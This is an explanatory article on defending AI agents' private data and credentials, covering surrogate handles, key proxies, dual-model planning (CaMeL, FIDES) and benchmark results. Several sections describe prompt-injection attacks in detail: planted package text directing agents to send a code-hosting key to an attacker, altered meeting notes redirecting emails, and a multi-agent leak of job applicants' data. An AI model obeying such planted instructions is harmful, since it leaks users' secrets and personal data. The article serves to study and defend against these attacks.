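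In one example, a company wants to import contact details from a spreadsheet into Salesforce, a customer database. The model writes a program that loops through the rows and updates the matching records. The program runs outside the model, which receives only what the program prints. If the program prints some rows, the MCP client, which carries messages between the agent and its tools, replaces the personal data with labels such as [EMAIL_1] and [PHONE_1]. When a later tool call contains a label, the client looks up the real value.

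Handles suit work that moves data without judging it. A model can match the "Email" column to the "Email" field without reading the addresses. It would be less help with a spreadsheet full of misspelt addresses, because the handle [EMAIL_1] looks the same whether the address is right or wrong.

Anthropic reports no privacy test, and its engineers don't explain how the client would recognise personal data. A column of phone numbers is easy to recognise, but free-text notes would raise the same difficulties as Mr Teague's letters. The company also needs a secure, closed-off environment to run the program, because a model wrote it.

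### Keys that stay outside the agent

A program can often keep credentials from an agent without giving the agent surrogates for them. Kenney and colleagues describe a design in which the model chooses only the name of a connection, such as the company's code-hosting account, and a trusted program adds the key to the outgoing request. They tested the design on Corvic Security Vault, apparently their employer's product, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

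*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents in healthcare. A small program called a proxy runs beside each agent and holds all the agent's keys. The agent sends the proxy a request without a key, and the proxy adds the right one and forwards the request. The proxy also limits the number, size and destinations of the agent's requests. An audit had found keys scattered through settings files, some of which any user of the machine could read. With the keys in the proxy, the agent can't print one by accident.

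An intruder who takes over the agent can still send requests through the proxy, and might delete a company's files with a key he never sees. But his access ends when the operator shuts the agent down, whereas a stolen copy of the key would work until somebody revoked it.

The proxy seems better than an invented key when the operator knows in advance which services the agent will use. Invented keys are still useful for replacing real keys that turn up unexpectedly in old configuration files or in the output of ps.

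### When to restore a value and how long to remember it

Ma and colleagues' BodhiPromptShield can replace a value with a random string and a counter, which don't reveal even the value's type. Like Veil-Then-Reveal, it uses new surrogates for every session. The operator encrypts the mapping from surrogates to values, keeps it out of prompts, search indexes and ordinary logs, and deletes it soon after the task ends. A separate log records each restoration but not the restored value.

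In the reference design, a thief who has only the log or the surrogates recovers nothing. One who steals a session's credentials can restore every value in that session but none from other sessions, while one who steals the master secret can restore the values in all of them. These results follow from the design and were not measured in a running product, but they show why it is worth keeping a separate mapping for each session.

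If the software restores the real values while the agent is still planning, they enter the searches, notes and logs that the replacement was meant to keep them out of. In 200 simulated tasks, early restoration left 51.0 per cent of the protected values readable in the text passed on to the agent, compared with 1.6 per cent when the software waited until an authorised tool needed them. Ma and colleagues write that waiting lowers helpfulness by 0.11 points on a three-point scale, but in their table late restoration has the higher score, 2.26 against 2.15. The ranges of uncertainty overlap, so waiting probably reduces helpfulness little, if at all.

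An assistant that remembers its users needs a mapping that lasts beyond each task. If Ines Marlow tells it in March which clinic she attends, it still needs the mapping for that clinic to book an appointment there in June.

*MemPrivacy* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a small model on the user's device to replace sensitive details with typed labels before anything reaches the servers. The device restores the details in the answer, and it keeps the mapping between labels and details for as long as the memory lasts. Chen and colleagues tested this with three memory systems, using 615 questions about simulated users. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

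| What the memory system received | LangMem | Mem0 | Memobase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real values | 65.4 | 68.6 | 38.6 |
| Typed labels, such as EMAIL_1 | 64.1 | 67.9 | 37.9 |
| Labels without a type, such as Mask_1 | 58.7 | 63.9 | 33.9 |
| Asterisks, with no way back | 38.7 | 26.8 | 21.6 |

Typed labels lowered performance by about one point. This agrees with SlotGuard's result on a quite different task, where the system also worked better when given the type of each value.

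But the result depends on the detector. When Chen and colleagues used GPT-5.2 instead of their own detector to find the sensitive details, Mem0's score with typed labels fell from 67.9 to 32.2. A poor detector may hide harmless preferences that the memory needs, or hide a detail in one message and leave it in the next. The team had trained its detector on data from the same generator as the test. On a benchmark by other researchers, switching to GPT-5.2 lowered Mem0's score by only about four points.

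As with the taxi records, labels that stay the same also let anyone who copies the server's memory link what Ines said in March to what she said in June. Chen and colleagues put passwords and API keys in a separate top category, which users can protect even if they leave everything else visible. An assistant has little reason to remember a password, so it is probably safest to discard it.

### A handle sent to the wrong recipient

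Suppose Alice asks her agent to install a free software package. An attacker has added a line to the package's instructions, telling AI agents to confirm the installation by sending the user's code-hosting key to a website. Planting instructions in text that an agent will read is called prompt injection. The model has seen only the invented key, but it can put that key in a request to the website. SlotGuard then finds the invented key in its table and inserts the real one because a tool call needs it, so the attacker receives a working key.

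mbgsec's *Code execution with MCP* (2025), a commentary on Anthropic's proposal, calls the replacement of data "a hard boundary where injections can’t get to the actual sensitive content". That is true of the model's view of the data. The injected instruction doesn't need the model to see the content, only to address it. The checks that Xia and Park describe cover the handle, its type and the folder that a path leads to. They say plainly that SlotGuard can't stop a theft by prompt injection.

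An agent can make the same mistake without an attacker. Mr Teague's assistant might send Ines's complaint to [EMAIL_2] instead of [EMAIL_1]. If the model had access to the real addresses, it could detect that one belonged to Ruth Marlow, the aunt Ines was complaining about. The numbered labels don't contain that information, so replacing the addresses may make this error more likely.

Ma and colleagues measured how much surrogates help against prompt injection. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent works with simulated banking and messaging tools while planted text tries to redirect it. They chose 74 cases in which the attacker tried to have the user's data sent to him. The attack succeeded in 55 cases without protection, in 51 when the software restored values for any recipient, and in 47 when it restored them only for recipients the user had named in the request.

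The results are in the expected order, but the differences are too small to rule out chance. The data are compatible with the stricter rule allowing anything from 23 percentage points fewer successful attacks than no protection to about one point more. Ma and colleagues conclude that their system doesn't defend against prompt injection, because replacing data doesn't stop the model from following the wrong instructions. They add that the attacker usually gets a surrogate instead of a live identifier, which a count of successful attacks doesn't show.

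### A rule about where each value may go

For restoration to be safe, the runtime has to ask where the value is going as well as whether the handle is genuine. Payment networks do something similar when they limit a token to one merchant. Alice's runtime might use rules like these:

| Value behind the handle | Where the runtime may restore it | Where it must refuse |
|---|---|---|
| The path to layoff_bob.pdf | Programs that read files on her computer | Emails and web requests |
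| Her code-hosting key | The login field of requests to that host | Any other website, and the text of any message |
| A customer's email address | The email field of that customer's record | Other customers' records, and outside websites |

With the second rule, the attacker's website would receive an invented key that doesn't work. The rule has to be stored where the model can't change it, because planted text that can redirect the model could also make it approve a new destination. Anthropic mentions that a client could enforce fixed rules about where data may flow, and the proxy in *Caging the Agents* already has a list of permitted destinations.

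A rule for restoring a key needs to specify where in the request the key may go, as well as which website may receive it. If the runtime may restore Alice's key anywhere in a request to her code host, planted text could lead the agent to post the key there as a public comment, even though the host is an approved destination. A program that puts the key only in the login field prevents this.

Keys are the easy case because each one normally belongs to a single service. An email address or a bank account number may have many proper destinations, and the operator can't list them all in advance. If the runtime restores data only for recipients the user has named, it can handle "send this to Ruth Marlow" but not "reply to everyone who wrote this week" or "pay the attached invoice", where the recipient's details come from a document. An attacker can redirect a payment with a forged invoice if the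 runtime trusts the document. Otherwise, Alice has to approve each payment, and she may stop reading the requests after 30 approvals. Systems that track where each piece of data came from are designed to resolve such cases automatically.

A coding agent can also steal the key without using a handle, by running a command that reads the real configuration file and sends its contents to a website. The key doesn't pass through the transcript, so SlotGuard has nothing to restore or refuse. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* notes that a coding agent's commands run with the same authority as the developer. Alice therefore also needs limits on which files those commands can open and which websites they can reach.

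If a value is sent to the wrong place, cancelling its handle doesn't help, because the recipient already has the value itself. Alice can revoke the code-hosting key and create another, provided she knows that it leaked. She could use the restoration log that Ma and colleagues recommend to see which values her runtime released, and the log could also record where they went. But if the agent had emailed layoff_bob.pdf to the whole company, she could only confirm from the log that the news of Bob's dismissal had been sent, not undo the disclosure.

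## Agents whose planning model never sees the data

The attack on Alice's code-hosting key worked because the same model read the package's instructions and chose the next tool call. Another design splits these jobs between two models. The planning model calls the tools but sees only variable names in place of the data. The reading model receives the real content but has no tools, so planted instructions can mislead it but can't make it send anything.

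### Two models and a controller

The split comes from the programmer Simon Willison's *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023). He added a controller, ordinary software that stores the data and runs the tools. If a user asks for a summary of her latest email, the work goes like this:

1. The planning model asks the controller to fetch the email and call it $VAR1.
2. The controller fetches the email and keeps its text to itself.
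3. The planning model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller sends the email's text to the reading model and stores the answer as $VAR2.
5. The planning model asks the controller to display $VAR2, and the user reads the summary.

These variables are handles, like SlotGuard's labels, but the planning model here reads no outside text, while SlotGuard's model still reads all the text around the hidden values. Willison allowed one exception, which lets the planning model read answers from a fixed list, such as "spam" or "not spam". Software can check that the answer is on the list, and an answer like this is too short to contain an instruction.

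Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". He expected programmers to make mistakes that let untrusted text through to the planning model. He also warned that a planted instruction could make the reading model write a summary that persuades the user to paste private data into a malicious website.

### Sending Bob a document

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness, which is that an attacker can change a value without changing the plan. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains this with their example. Suppose Alice asks her agent to send Bob the document he asked for in their last meeting, and says that the meeting notes contain his email address and the document's name. The reading model has to find both, but if somebody has added a line to the notes telling AI systems to give a different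 address, it may return that one. The planning model can't see the address, so it sends the document there.

DeepMind's system, CaMeL, keeps the two models but has the planning model write its whole plan as a program, in a restricted version of the programming language Python. For Alice's request, the program might look like this:

```python
notes = get_latest_meeting_notes()
address = ask_reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes, answer=EmailAddress)
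title = ask_reader("Which document did Bob ask for?", notes, answer=Text)
document = get_file(title)
send_email(to=address, subject="The document you asked for", attachment=document)
```

The planning model writes these lines from Alice's request and a description of the tools. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, then carries them out. Suppose the notes say that Bob wants the supplier contract:

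| Variable | Value the interpreter holds | What the planning model sees | What the reading model sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| notes | The full meeting notes | The variable's name | The full notes |
| address | bob@acme.example | The variable's name | The address, which it finds in the notes |
| title | supplier_contract | The variable's name | The title, which it finds in the notes |
| document | The contract | The variable's name | Nothing |

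Neither model reads the contract, which goes straight from the file store to the email.

Before the last line runs, the interpreter traces the address back to the notes, which other people can edit, so it treats the address as untrusted. In a similar example, Willison describes a rule that lets the agent send an email only if the recipient is on a list of addresses the user trusts. Otherwise, the agent asks the user first. If the planted line had changed the address to bob@acme-files.example, Alice would have a chance to notice before anything was sent.

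The planted line could instead change the title, so that the agent fetches layoff_bob.pdf, the plan to dismiss Bob. The email would then go to the intended recipient with the wrong attachment. To prevent this, the interpreter also needs a record of who may read each document.

### Labels that follow each value

CaMeL tags every value with where it came from and who may read it. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's FIDES, which uses labels in much the same way. Each label marks a value as trusted or untrusted and lists its permitted readers.

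When the software derives one value from two others, the result's label combines the restrictions of both. The result is untrusted if either source is untrusted, and only people who may read both sources may read it. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

A policy then compares the labels with the tool call. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use two rules:

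- **Trusted action.** The call may go ahead if no untrusted data influenced the decision to make it, or any detail that has to be reliable, such as the recipient.
- **Permitted flow.** The call may go ahead if everyone who would receive the data is on its list of readers.

A tool that sends data has to satisfy at least one of them. The email with the dismissal plan fails both, because Bob's address came from the notes and Bob isn't a permitted reader of the plan. The email with the supplier contract passes if Bob already has access to the contract. If he doesn't, which may be why he asked for it, the agent has to ask Alice about a legitimate email.

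The labels can also stop a leak when nobody is attacking. In an example from Microsoft's *Information-flow control*, Alex asks an agent to reply to his unanswered emails. Priya has sent him early sales figures, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see them yet, has asked about them. Only Alex and Priya may read her email, and only Alex and Marco may read Marco's. Once the agent has read both, only Alex may read anything it writes, so it can't reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the agent could reply to him automatically.

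This addresses the main gap in SlotGuard, which checks that a handle is genuine before restoring the value but doesn't check whether the destination is allowed to have it. If the label on Alice's code-hosting key lists the code host as the key's only permitted reader, a request that sends the key to the attacker's website fails the permitted-flow rule. The software can often work out the permitted destinations from existing sharing lists, so nobody has to specify them for every value.

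Labels protect less reliably against an agent's own mistakes. Suppose Mr Teague gives his assistant the addresses of Ines and her aunt, and the assistant sends Ines's complaint to the aunt. This email breaks the permitted-flow rule, but it may satisfy the trusted-action rule if no outside text influenced the choice. Costa and colleagues assume that a disclosure is intentional if it was decided on in a trusted context. Mr Teague could require every email to satisfy both rules, but that would also block the letter he wants to send the aunt about the boiler, because its contents come from Ines's complaint.

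### Planning one step at a time

CaMeL's planning model commits to a program before any tool runs, while the planning model in FIDES chooses one tool call at a time, like an ordinary agent. After each call, the software shows the model the trusted parts of the result and puts the untrusted parts into variables.

The planning model may open a variable, but everything it decides afterwards counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks most actions with consequences. The planning model can often avoid this restriction by asking the reading model a yes-or-no question. Suppose a user wants her agent to check three emails and add a meeting to her calendar if one of them requests it. The planning model opens only the reading model's "yes". The reading model then extracts the date and the names into another variable, which goes to the calendar tool unopened. A planted instruction could turn the "yes"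 into a "no", or put the wrong date in the calendar, but it couldn't add a step that sends an email.

*SPA* (2026) extends the approach to assistants that handle a series of requests. Microsoft has added FIDES as an experimental feature to its toolkit for building agents, according to the company's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings that Ma and colleagues also used to test their surrogates. With GPT-4o, 152 planted attacks succeeded against an unprotected agent and none against FIDES with its policy checks on. When the team switched the checks off but still hid untrusted data in variables, 21 attacks succeeded, because the planning model could still open a variable and follow the instructions inside.

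The figure of zero successful attacks depends partly on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against the full system, but the team examined and rejected them. Across all the agents it tested, the team excluded cases where the policy had blocked the attacker's action, where the policy had allowed a message that leaked nothing, and where the attack had changed some text but not the agent's actions. The result therefore means that no attack broke the policy, though an attacker might still have corrupted a summary.

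The protection also reduced the number of tasks the agent could finish. The table shows the percentage completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent, using GPT-4o | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no policy checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

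The simple average of task completion rates across the four settings falls from 84 per cent for the unprotected agent to 50 per cent for FIDES. Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completes 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent under the same checks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model from OpenAI, the lead grew to 16 points. FIDES did worst in travel, where the policy let agents use many tools even after reading untrusted text. Hiding the data brought little benefit there, and GPT-4o sometimes confused the variables. With o1, FIDES completed 68 per cent of the travel tasks.

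Kolluri and colleagues, from the same Microsoft group, object to comparing a protected agent with an unprotected one that nobody supervises. Real agents often ask a person to approve every action with consequences. They counted the tasks that agents could complete without asking anyone, using OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Agent | Tasks completed without any human approval |
|---|---|
| Ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential action | 24.3% |
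| FIDES | 50.1% |
| Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the planning model about the labels and rules | 59.1% |

This comparison is fair for a company that would otherwise make its staff approve each action, but less relevant to one that lets its agents run unsupervised and accepts the risk.

Neither team counts the extra model tokens used on AgentDojo. Costa and colleagues write that each question to the reading model adds a step, which takes more time and tokens, and that they haven't tried to make FIDES efficient. Microsoft mentions a partial saving, because long untrusted documents stay out of the transcript that the planning model rereads. On a web-browsing benchmark, Prudentia took about as many steps as an unprotected agent, but the only tasks were posting a comment or upvoting a post, and neither required the agent to read untrusted text.

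### Newer models

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with more recent models. They divided AgentDojo's tools among several specialised agents under a coordinating agent, and ran 949 attacks on each model. With no protection, the attacks succeeded 36.1 per cent of the time against GPT-4.1, 1.5 per cent against Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. With CaMeL in every agent, the success rate fell to 0.5 per cent against GPT-4.1 and to zero against Fable 5.

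Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding from GPT-5.5's result that good models no longer need the split. They note that the benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks, and that people who adapted their attacks to the model in a large public competition had some success against every leading model. CaMeL's fixed plan doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

The loss in completed tasks seems to be shrinking. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, CaMeL reduced completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for GPT-5.5 and Fable 5. That is still a large loss for an agent that only sorts newsletters, but it is probably worth accepting for one that can pay invoices or send out personnel files.

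### When the plan depends on the content

Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the planning model has to know. Their percentages work out as follows:

| What the task requires | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Moving data unread | 26 | Forward the three latest emails |
| Having the reading model process the data | 51 | Summarise the emails and send the summary |
| Choosing actions according to the data | 20 | Carry out the instructions in a file |

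With a good enough model, FIDES would complete all the tasks in the first two rows. The 20 tasks in the last row are harder, and 16 of them are in banking and Slack. If a user asks the agent to follow the instructions in a file, the planning model has to read them, and the policy then blocks any payment they call for. The designers intended this block because the software cannot distinguish an honest bill from a forged one.

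Some apparent successes were lucky guesses. In one task, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the payment descriptions because outsiders can write them. The planning model received only trusted details such as amounts and dates, judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. AgentDojo counted this as correct.

CaMeL has more trouble with unexpected results because it can follow only the branches already in its program. Peters-Gill and colleagues attribute most of the failed tasks to this. In several cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or different dates. The program carried on because the planning model had written it without seeing the answer and hadn't included a check for this. The planning model also needs a description of each tool's output format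 in advance, so the team had to add descriptions to all the tools.

*Twin Agent* (2026) describes loosening the restriction by letting the agent replan or by giving the planning model a limited description of what the reading model found. Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document. If an email contains ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving ten actions separately. But if she overlooks a planted eleventh job, the agent will treat it as her own instruction.

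### Ways around the checks

The split can fail when one agent gives work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of agents to send Julie a summary of some job applications, and planted an instruction in the database to send the data to an outside email address as well. The coordinating agent's planning model never saw this instruction, but its program copied the summary, including the instruction, into a request to the messaging agent. That agent's planning model treated the request as a user's and emailed the applicants' details to the outside address. The team fixed this by making agents pass data to each other in separate variables, after which no attack on the benchmark succeeded.

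An attacker may also influence a value without supplying it. Suppose Alice's program sets the recipient to the sales team but changes it to the legal team if the notes mention a dispute. Alice supplied both addresses, so both are trusted, but whoever edits the notes can decide which team gets the document. Garby (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, criticises CaMeL's interpreter for missing some dependencies of this kind, particularly when the program skips the branch that would have changed the value. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) finds that labels that follow only the data don't protect every plan. However, the attacker can choose only among recipients already in the plan.

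Policies are also hard to write for agents that operate a computer by clicking on the screen. A rule about `send_email` is easy to state, but the meaning of a click depends on what is under the pointer, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) explains.

Even with well-defined tools, someone has to write the rules and label the data. If a developer forgets to label a tool in Microsoft's release, the tool's data counts as trusted and public, the most permissive combination. Microsoft is asking developers whether to reverse this default, which would be safer but cause more interruptions.

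### Where the reading model runs

Willison, DeepMind and Microsoft designed these systems to stop malicious instructions, but the reading model still receives real values. In Alice's case, it reads the full meeting notes. If that model runs on a provider's servers, the provider can log them, as it could with an ordinary agent.

The DeepMind researchers suggest using a smaller reading model on the user's own computer, since finding an address in a text is easier than planning. The planning model's provider would then receive Alice's request but none of the notes, which is less than SlotGuard reveals. But Costa and colleagues used the same model for planning and reading, as did Peters-Gill and colleagues, who reached their models through an outside router. Neither study shows how many tasks an agent would complete with a small local reader. Microsoft's sample program uses GPT-4o mini, which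 runs in the cloud.

FIDES may also show private data to the planning model. In the AgentDojo tests, the software hid data only if it was untrusted. The pharmacy's customer database would presumably count as trusted, so with the same settings, the planning model would read Ines Marlow's name next to her insulin order. The labels would stop the agent from emailing her record to a stranger, but the planning model's provider would already have it.

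The pharmacy could set FIDES to hide confidential data as well, and run the reading model on its own computers. The planning model's provider would then receive only what the staff typed, the trusted public data and any answers the planning model opened. If an employee typed "Has Ines Marlow's insulin shipped?", the provider would still learn about Marlow's diabetes from the question.

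## Which tasks need the real value

An agent can find out whether Ines Marlow's insulin has shipped without reading her name or the name of the medicine. It can't say whether a new medicine is safe for her unless some model knows that she takes insulin. What matters is what the task does with the value:

| What the task does | Example | What the surrogate has to preserve |
|---|---|---|
| Carries the value | Copy Ines's email address from an order to a delivery form | Nothing, as long as the runtime restores it correctly |
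| Compares it | Check that the prescription and the order name the same person | Whether two values are the same |
| Computes with it | Count the days until her next clinic visit | Order and distance |
| Interprets it | Decide whether her blood sugar reading of 3.1 is dangerous | Its meaning |
| Judges whether it is authentic | Tell whether an email came from her clinic or an imitator | Every character, and sometimes the look of the document |

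If this ordering is right, surrogates should do little harm in the first row and more in each row below. Carrying does work well when a surrogate shows what type of value it replaces, as SlotGuard's file paths did. The evidence for the other rows is mixed.

### Two spellings of one name

Suppose the name is "INES MARLOW" on the prescription and "Ines Marlow" on the order. A program that computes surrogates from the exact characters produces two unrelated ones, so the model infers that the pharmacy is about to send one woman's insulin to another.

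The program therefore has to standardise both names before it replaces them. Elmahallawy and colleagues' method ignores capitals and extra spaces, which solves this case but not "Marlow, Ines" or "I. Marlow". Card numbers are easier, because 4012-8888-8888-1881 and 4012888888881881 get the same encrypted digits, so a model can match them.

Nobody can make this correction later from the surrogates alone. A clerk who sees "Marlow" and "Marlowe" will suspect a typing error, but [PERSON_1] and [PERSON_2] look no more alike than any other pair. Ignoring more differences risks giving two people the same surrogate. If the program reduced every name to an initial and a surname, Ines and her cousin Ian would share one.

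### An awkward result from document search

Deußer and colleagues tested five models of GPT-4o mini's generation on eleven benchmarks, once with the original text and once with numbered labels in place of the real values. They restored the real values in the answers before scoring them. The labels typically lowered scores by less than five percentage points on school science, everyday reasoning and following instructions.

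The largest losses came on RGB, a benchmark in which models answer questions from documents supplied with them. Scores fell by 22 to 47 points, with GPT-4o mini losing the most. This doesn't fit the ordering well, because finding a name in a document and repeating it sounds like comparing and carrying. The team says scores fell because such tasks depend on specific names. Detection errors may also have contributed. The detector found about 91 per cent of the items it should have replaced, and if it replaces a company's name in the question but misses it in the document, the model can't match the two.

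On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, all five models did at least as well with labels as with the real names. A familiar name may prompt a false association that a label doesn't.

These benchmarks probably overstate how much replacing names with labels would hurt a model's work on private letters. When a label replaces the word "Europe", the model can no longer use the large amount of information about Europe from its training. Replacing Ines Marlow's name removes much less, because the training included nothing about her.

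### When a substitute becomes a false premise

*Demystifying the Privacy-Utility Trade-off in LLM Interactions* (Liu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) examined how the effect of hiding private details depends on what the user wants. The researchers collected 9,757 prompts, including 5,928 from real conversations and 3,829 to which a model had added details from invented personal profiles. For the main experiment, they used the 384 prompts with exactly five sensitive statements, so that the amount of private information would not affect the comparison.

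They sorted the prompts into six kinds of request and the statements into seven kinds of private information, which gives a matrix of 42 combinations. Gemini 2.5 Flash removed one statement at a time and answered both versions of the prompt. A second model, trained to predict which answers people prefer, scored the answers. These are some of the changes in score after a removal:

| Kind of request | Information removed | Change in score |
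|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a task | Family, friends and colleagues | −14.25 |
| Personal conversation and support | Health | −5.78 |
| Personal conversation and support | Family, friends and colleagues | −2.07 |
| Analysis and reasoning | Health | +0.12 |
| Carrying out a task | Health | +0.19 |
| Looking up information | Finances | +0.56 |

Health information mattered a lot when users wanted support and hardly at all when they wanted analysis, so a program that always hides it, or never does, will be wrong for many requests. This supports sorting by task instead of by type of data. It doesn't confirm the five rows above, because "carrying out a task" includes writing code, formatting text and delegating errands, which could involve any of those rows.

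Liu and colleagues then replaced the statements with plausible alternatives instead of removing them. For health information in task requests, scores were 14.04 points lower with replacement than with removal. Removal had raised the score by 0.19, so replacement must have lowered it by about 13.85.

They explain that the model treats the substitute as a fact and builds its answer on it. Suppose Ines asks for a week of meals that suit her diabetes. If her software removes the diabetes, she gets a general plan and may notice that something is missing. If it substitutes coeliac disease, she gets a careful gluten-free plan that may contain far too much sugar, and putting the word "diabetes" back in the heading would make that plan more dangerous.

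Replacement did better than removal in two other cases, though by much less. It scored 1.64 points higher for health information in personal conversations, where an invented illness still led to a sympathetic reply. For finances in problem solving, it scored 1.33 points higher because the model could show the right calculation on a made-up sum. The user can then repeat it with the real figure.

The exact figures may be unreliable. The 384 prompts contain 1,920 sensitive statements. If 3 per cent of these concern health, as in the full collection, that is about 60 statements, or ten for each kind of request, so differences such as +0.12 could easily be due to chance. In task requests, removing social information and interests together scored 47.8 points better than the sum of the separate effects would predict. Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that removing noise helps the model to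 focus, but a few extreme scores seem a more likely explanation, since removing social information alone did serious harm.

The team also trained a small local model, Veilmind-4B, to keep, remove or replace each detail according to the request. In its more private mode, 66 per cent of answers were at least as good as the answers to the original prompts, but 40.5 per cent of the sensitive statements remained in the text it sent. In its more useful mode, the figures were 87 and 72.8 per cent.

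One of the team's examples received full marks for usefulness despite its errors, which suggests that the quality scores are generous. A user asked for the most scenic drive from Belgrade to Rome. Veilmind changed the cities to "a city in the Balkans" and "a city in Italy", and the remote model recommended the overnight ferry from Dubrovnik to Bari. Veilmind then restored the city names and described the ferry trip as a route "by car" across the Strait of Otranto, which is well south of that crossing.

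Simpler measures are also unreliable. *Tau-Eval* (2025) compared several measures of how closely an altered text resembles the original, including the BERTScore that Jathanna used, with performance on tasks. None consistently predicted how much an alteration would reduce performance, and the reduction varied greatly between tasks. A company that wants to know whether its agent can work on surrogates has to test the agent on the company's own tasks.

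### Three dates

A program can calculate the time between two dates from their surrogates only if the surrogates are the same distance apart. Elmahallawy and colleagues give the example of an article from 12 August 2014 whose author revised it 878 days later, on 6 January 2017. If their program encrypts each date separately, the first becomes 30 December 1981 and the second becomes 4 March 1909, which puts the revision 26,599 days before the article.

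To prevent this, the program can move every date in a document by the same secret number of days. Their second example is a patient's record, which the program moves back by 3,328 days:

| | Real date | Shifted date |
|---|---|---|
| Birth | 12 April 1958 | 2 March 1949 |
| Clinic visit | 30 July 2026 | 19 June 2017 |
| Follow-up visit | 15 September 2026 | 5 August 2017 |
| Today | 13 August 2026 | 3 July 2017 |

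In both columns, the patient is 68 at the first visit and the follow-up comes 47 days later. If the model calculates the date 30 days after the shifted visit, it gets 19 July 2017. The program then adds 3,328 days and shows the user 29 August 2026, which is 30 days after the real visit.

The last row is optional. Without it, the model uses 13 August 2026 as today's date and places the patient's follow-up nine years in the past. If the prompt also gives today's date as 3 July 2017, the follow-up is again 33 days away.

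Elmahallawy and colleagues tested this on 97 documents with two dates each, using Llama-3.2-3B. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| What the model saw | Which date came first | Past or future | A newly calculated date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real dates | 100 | 73.2 | 100 |
| Each date encrypted separately | 53.6 | 24.7 | 0 |
| One shift for the whole document | 100 | 5.2 | 97.9 |
| The same shift, also applied to today | 100 | 77.3 | 97.9 |

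With separate encryption, the model ordered the dates about as well as random guessing would. Also shifting today's date returned every measure to roughly its level with real dates.

However, shifting today's date makes the size of the shift easy to work out. Anyone who knows that the request arrived on 13 August 2026 can subtract the shifted date, 3 July 2017, get 3,328 days and recover every date in the record. Elmahallawy and colleagues acknowledge this, and a provider normally knows when a request arrives. The method therefore protects the dates only from someone who gets the text without knowing the time of the request.

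Another version leaves today's date unchanged and limits the shift so that past dates stay in the past and future dates in the future. In this record, the dates can move at most 13 days forward or 32 days back. The program moved them back 27 days, so the provider can work out the real dates to within about a month.

All the shifts also reveal the gaps between dates, including the patient's age at each visit. The program avoids shifts of whole weeks, because clinics see more patients on some weekdays and an attacker could use that pattern. The shifts therefore change the day of the week, which misleads a model that needs it. The real follow-up is on a Tuesday, but its surrogate falls on a Saturday, so a model might warn the patient that the clinic will be closed.

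### Getting an answer without showing the value

A model often needs only a fact about a value. For example, an agent that sells wine has to know whether a customer is over 18. A tool in the trusted runtime can check the birth date and return "yes" or "no".

Even a yes-or-no answer can reveal a lot if someone can ask repeatedly. A website that asks every day whether a customer is at least 18 can work out her full birth date when the answer changes to "yes" on her eighteenth birthday. If the website can also choose the age, seven questions are enough to find any age from 0 to 127. The operator should fix the question in advance and limit how often anyone can ask it.

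For calculations, the model can write a program that runs in the trusted runtime, as in Anthropic's proposal for moving data between tools. The program would subtract the real dates and return "33 days". It would also get the weekday right, and the provider would learn only the result. But the model has to write the program without seeing the data, so if a date is recorded as "mid-September", the program will probably fail. Error messages often include the value that caused the problem, so the runtime has to check them before passing them to the model.

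A local model can also read the value and pass on a conclusion, like the separate reading model in a split agent. This allows interpretation as well as calculation, provided a model that fits on the user's computer is good enough. In Liu and colleagues' tests of finding sensitive statements, a model with 4 billion parameters succeeded 52.4 per cent of the time before special training and 72.7 per cent after it, compared with 77.4 per cent for the much larger model that trained it. Training closed most of the gap on this narrow task, but the tests give little evidence about whether the small model could interpret a blood test.

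### Blurred values over many turns

Sometimes an approximate value is enough. The user's software can add a random amount to a blood test result before sending it, so that the recipient can't tell the true result from others close to it. *Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) shows how this protection weakens when an agent adds a separate random amount to each answer.

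Suppose a patient weighs 80 kilograms, and a diet service already knows that she is 1.80 metres tall. When the service asks for her weight, her agent sends a blurred value of 84. When it asks for her body mass index (weight divided by height squared), the agent sends 24.1 instead of the true 24.7. The service multiplies 24.1 by 3.24, the square of her height, and gets 78.1. The average of 84 and 78.1 is about 81, which is closer to her true weight than either one. More answers would usually bring the estimate closer still, with the error shrinking roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of answers.

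Some formulas make the leak worse. On a scale from 1 to 100, the values 1 and 2 are close together, so a little noise hides which one is real. Their reciprocals, 1 and 0.5, are about half the scale apart, because reciprocals of these values run only from 0.01 to 1. Noise of the same size relative to the scale no longer hides the difference.

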